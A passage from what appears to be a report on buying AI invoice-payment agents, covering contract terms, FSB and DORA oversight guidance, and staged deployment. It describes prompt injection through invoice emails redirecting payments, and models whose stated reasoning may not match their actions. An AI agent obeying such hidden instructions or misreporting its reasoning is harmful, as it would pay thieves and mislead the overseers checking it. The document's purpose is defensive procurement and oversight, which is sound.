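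Audit rights let the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the supplier directly. Most buyers will never use them because an audit can cost more than the agent, but they are worth having in case of an incident. Several customers can also split the cost through a pooled audit.

Incident reporting is difficult when a supplier knows about a flaw but hasn't repaired it, as with EchoLeak. A contract could require that, within a day of confirming a serious flaw, the supplier tell customers to lower the agent's payment limit or switch off a tool. The supplier would not have to explain why.

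After an incident, the buyer and the supplier will both need to know what the agent did. AIUC argues against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, since that account may not match the steps it took. It recommends recording the agent's inputs, which tools it called and with what details, whose permissions it used, who approved the action and what happened next. For a €4,900 payment to a thief, these records would show whether the destination came from the supplier database or from the invoice. The contract should give the buyer the records in a form it can read without the supplier's help.

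The buyer's last resort is to recover losses from the supplier, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability at around a year's fees. If the agent costs $30,000 a year, that cap is lower than a single $50,000 payment. The buyer can ask for a separate cap for unauthorised payments, equal to the most the agent could pay out before someone stops it. A start-up may agree to this and still be unable to pay, in which case a lower limit on the agent's payments protects the buyer better than a higher liability cap.

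### What financial firms and their regulators ask for

Financial firms are a useful comparison because regulators hold them responsible for work they hand to suppliers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in draft on 10 June, lists 12 practices. According to AIUC, one of them covers audit rights, pooled audits, and third-party certifications and attestations. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft also called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold.

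The FSB published the final version on 15 October and strengthened the parts on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that agents do not reason like humans. That seems right, because an agent's good record with one model is little evidence of how it will behave with the next, whereas an employee with five good years in accounts will probably still be careful after moving to another desk.

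These practices are voluntary. In its June announcement, the FSB (2026) said it did not intend to create an international standard or prescribe an approach. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that they will influence supervisors anyway, and notes that they fit with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is binding. Article 30 of DORA requires financial firms' contracts with suppliers that support critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, and notice of developments that could materially affect the service. An ordinary company can copy those terms, though it has less power to insist on them than a large bank.

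AIUC told the FSB that certificates covering a supplier as a whole do not show that a particular agent is properly configured at a particular customer. This is correct, though it also favors AIUC, whose certificate covers individual agents. AIUC also warned that if many firms rely on a few assurance providers or test methods, they can all be wrongly confident at the same time. This warning carries more weight because it goes against AIUC's interest.

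Surveys show much more about what buyers have bought than about what they demand. TechCentral cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were using agents. More than half of those users, 29% of all respondents, were still running pilots. PYMNTS cites its own research arm's finding that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed newer AI tools in their data and technology work. Neither outlet says who paid for the research, and the figures don't show whether firms read an audit report before adopting the tools.

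The evidence on that is mostly anecdotal and comes from people with something to sell. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said that clients of its members, who sell the tests, had been asking for more information about testers' AI credentials. Parikh, whose company sells security software, called monitoring agents as if they were users "the part nobody budgets for". Deepdelver's account of large customers who never opened a SOC 2 report covers only one supplier. A survey of what buyers requested, what they received and which purchases they cancelled as a result would be more useful than another count of adopters.

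### Whether small suppliers can afford this

A small supplier could reasonably object that only large companies can meet such demands. Suppose it has five engineers and 40 customers, and each customer wants its own two-day review every year. Those reviews would take 80 days, more than a third of one engineer's working year, before the cost of a red team. Buyers might then end up with the supplier that has the largest compliance department, even if another supplier's agent is safer.

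Customers can share much of the work. If an independent test costs $60,000, 40 customers could cover it by paying $1,500 each. One completed AI-CAIQ in the STAR registry can replace 40 different questionnaires. But a shared test covers only the standard product, so each customer still has to check its own permissions and bank connection.

Staged deployment lets the company gather evidence while the agent can do little damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. For the first month, the invoice agent would only suggest payments, and the company would compare them with what its employees paid. The agent could then draft payments for approval, and later pay small amounts to known accounts. If it handles 6,000 invoices over three months without a serious mistake, the 3/n rule gives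 an upper bound of about 0.05% on the rate of such mistakes. This is good evidence about ordinary errors but almost none about attacks, since the agent may not have been attacked during that time.

The most effective reply is to replace proof with tighter permissions. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* describes the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two high-risk capabilities in one session. One is processing untrustworthy input, such as a stranger's email. In the version Meta published in 2025, the other two are access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three.

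The supplier could split the agent in two. One agent would read the email and output only an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. The other would look up the order and draft the payment without seeing the email. A hidden instruction to pay a new account couldn't reach the second agent, because none of the three fields can hold it. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but ordinary code can check that against the order.

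A limit works the same way. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $2,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that each day, even if every attack on the model succeeds. The supplier no longer has to prove that its model resists expert attackers, and the buyer can test the limit in an afternoon.

So the objection mostly applies to agents that act without human approval. The six tests take a supplier's engineer a few hours, and a supplier that can't spare those hours for a customer probably can't respond to an incident either. An independent test by skilled attackers is expensive, but the buyer can do without one if employees approve every payment. The company could buy the invoice agent from a small supplier now if the agent passes the six tests and only drafts payments. If the supplier later wants customers to let the agent pay $50,000 without approval, it should be able to afford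 the independent test first.
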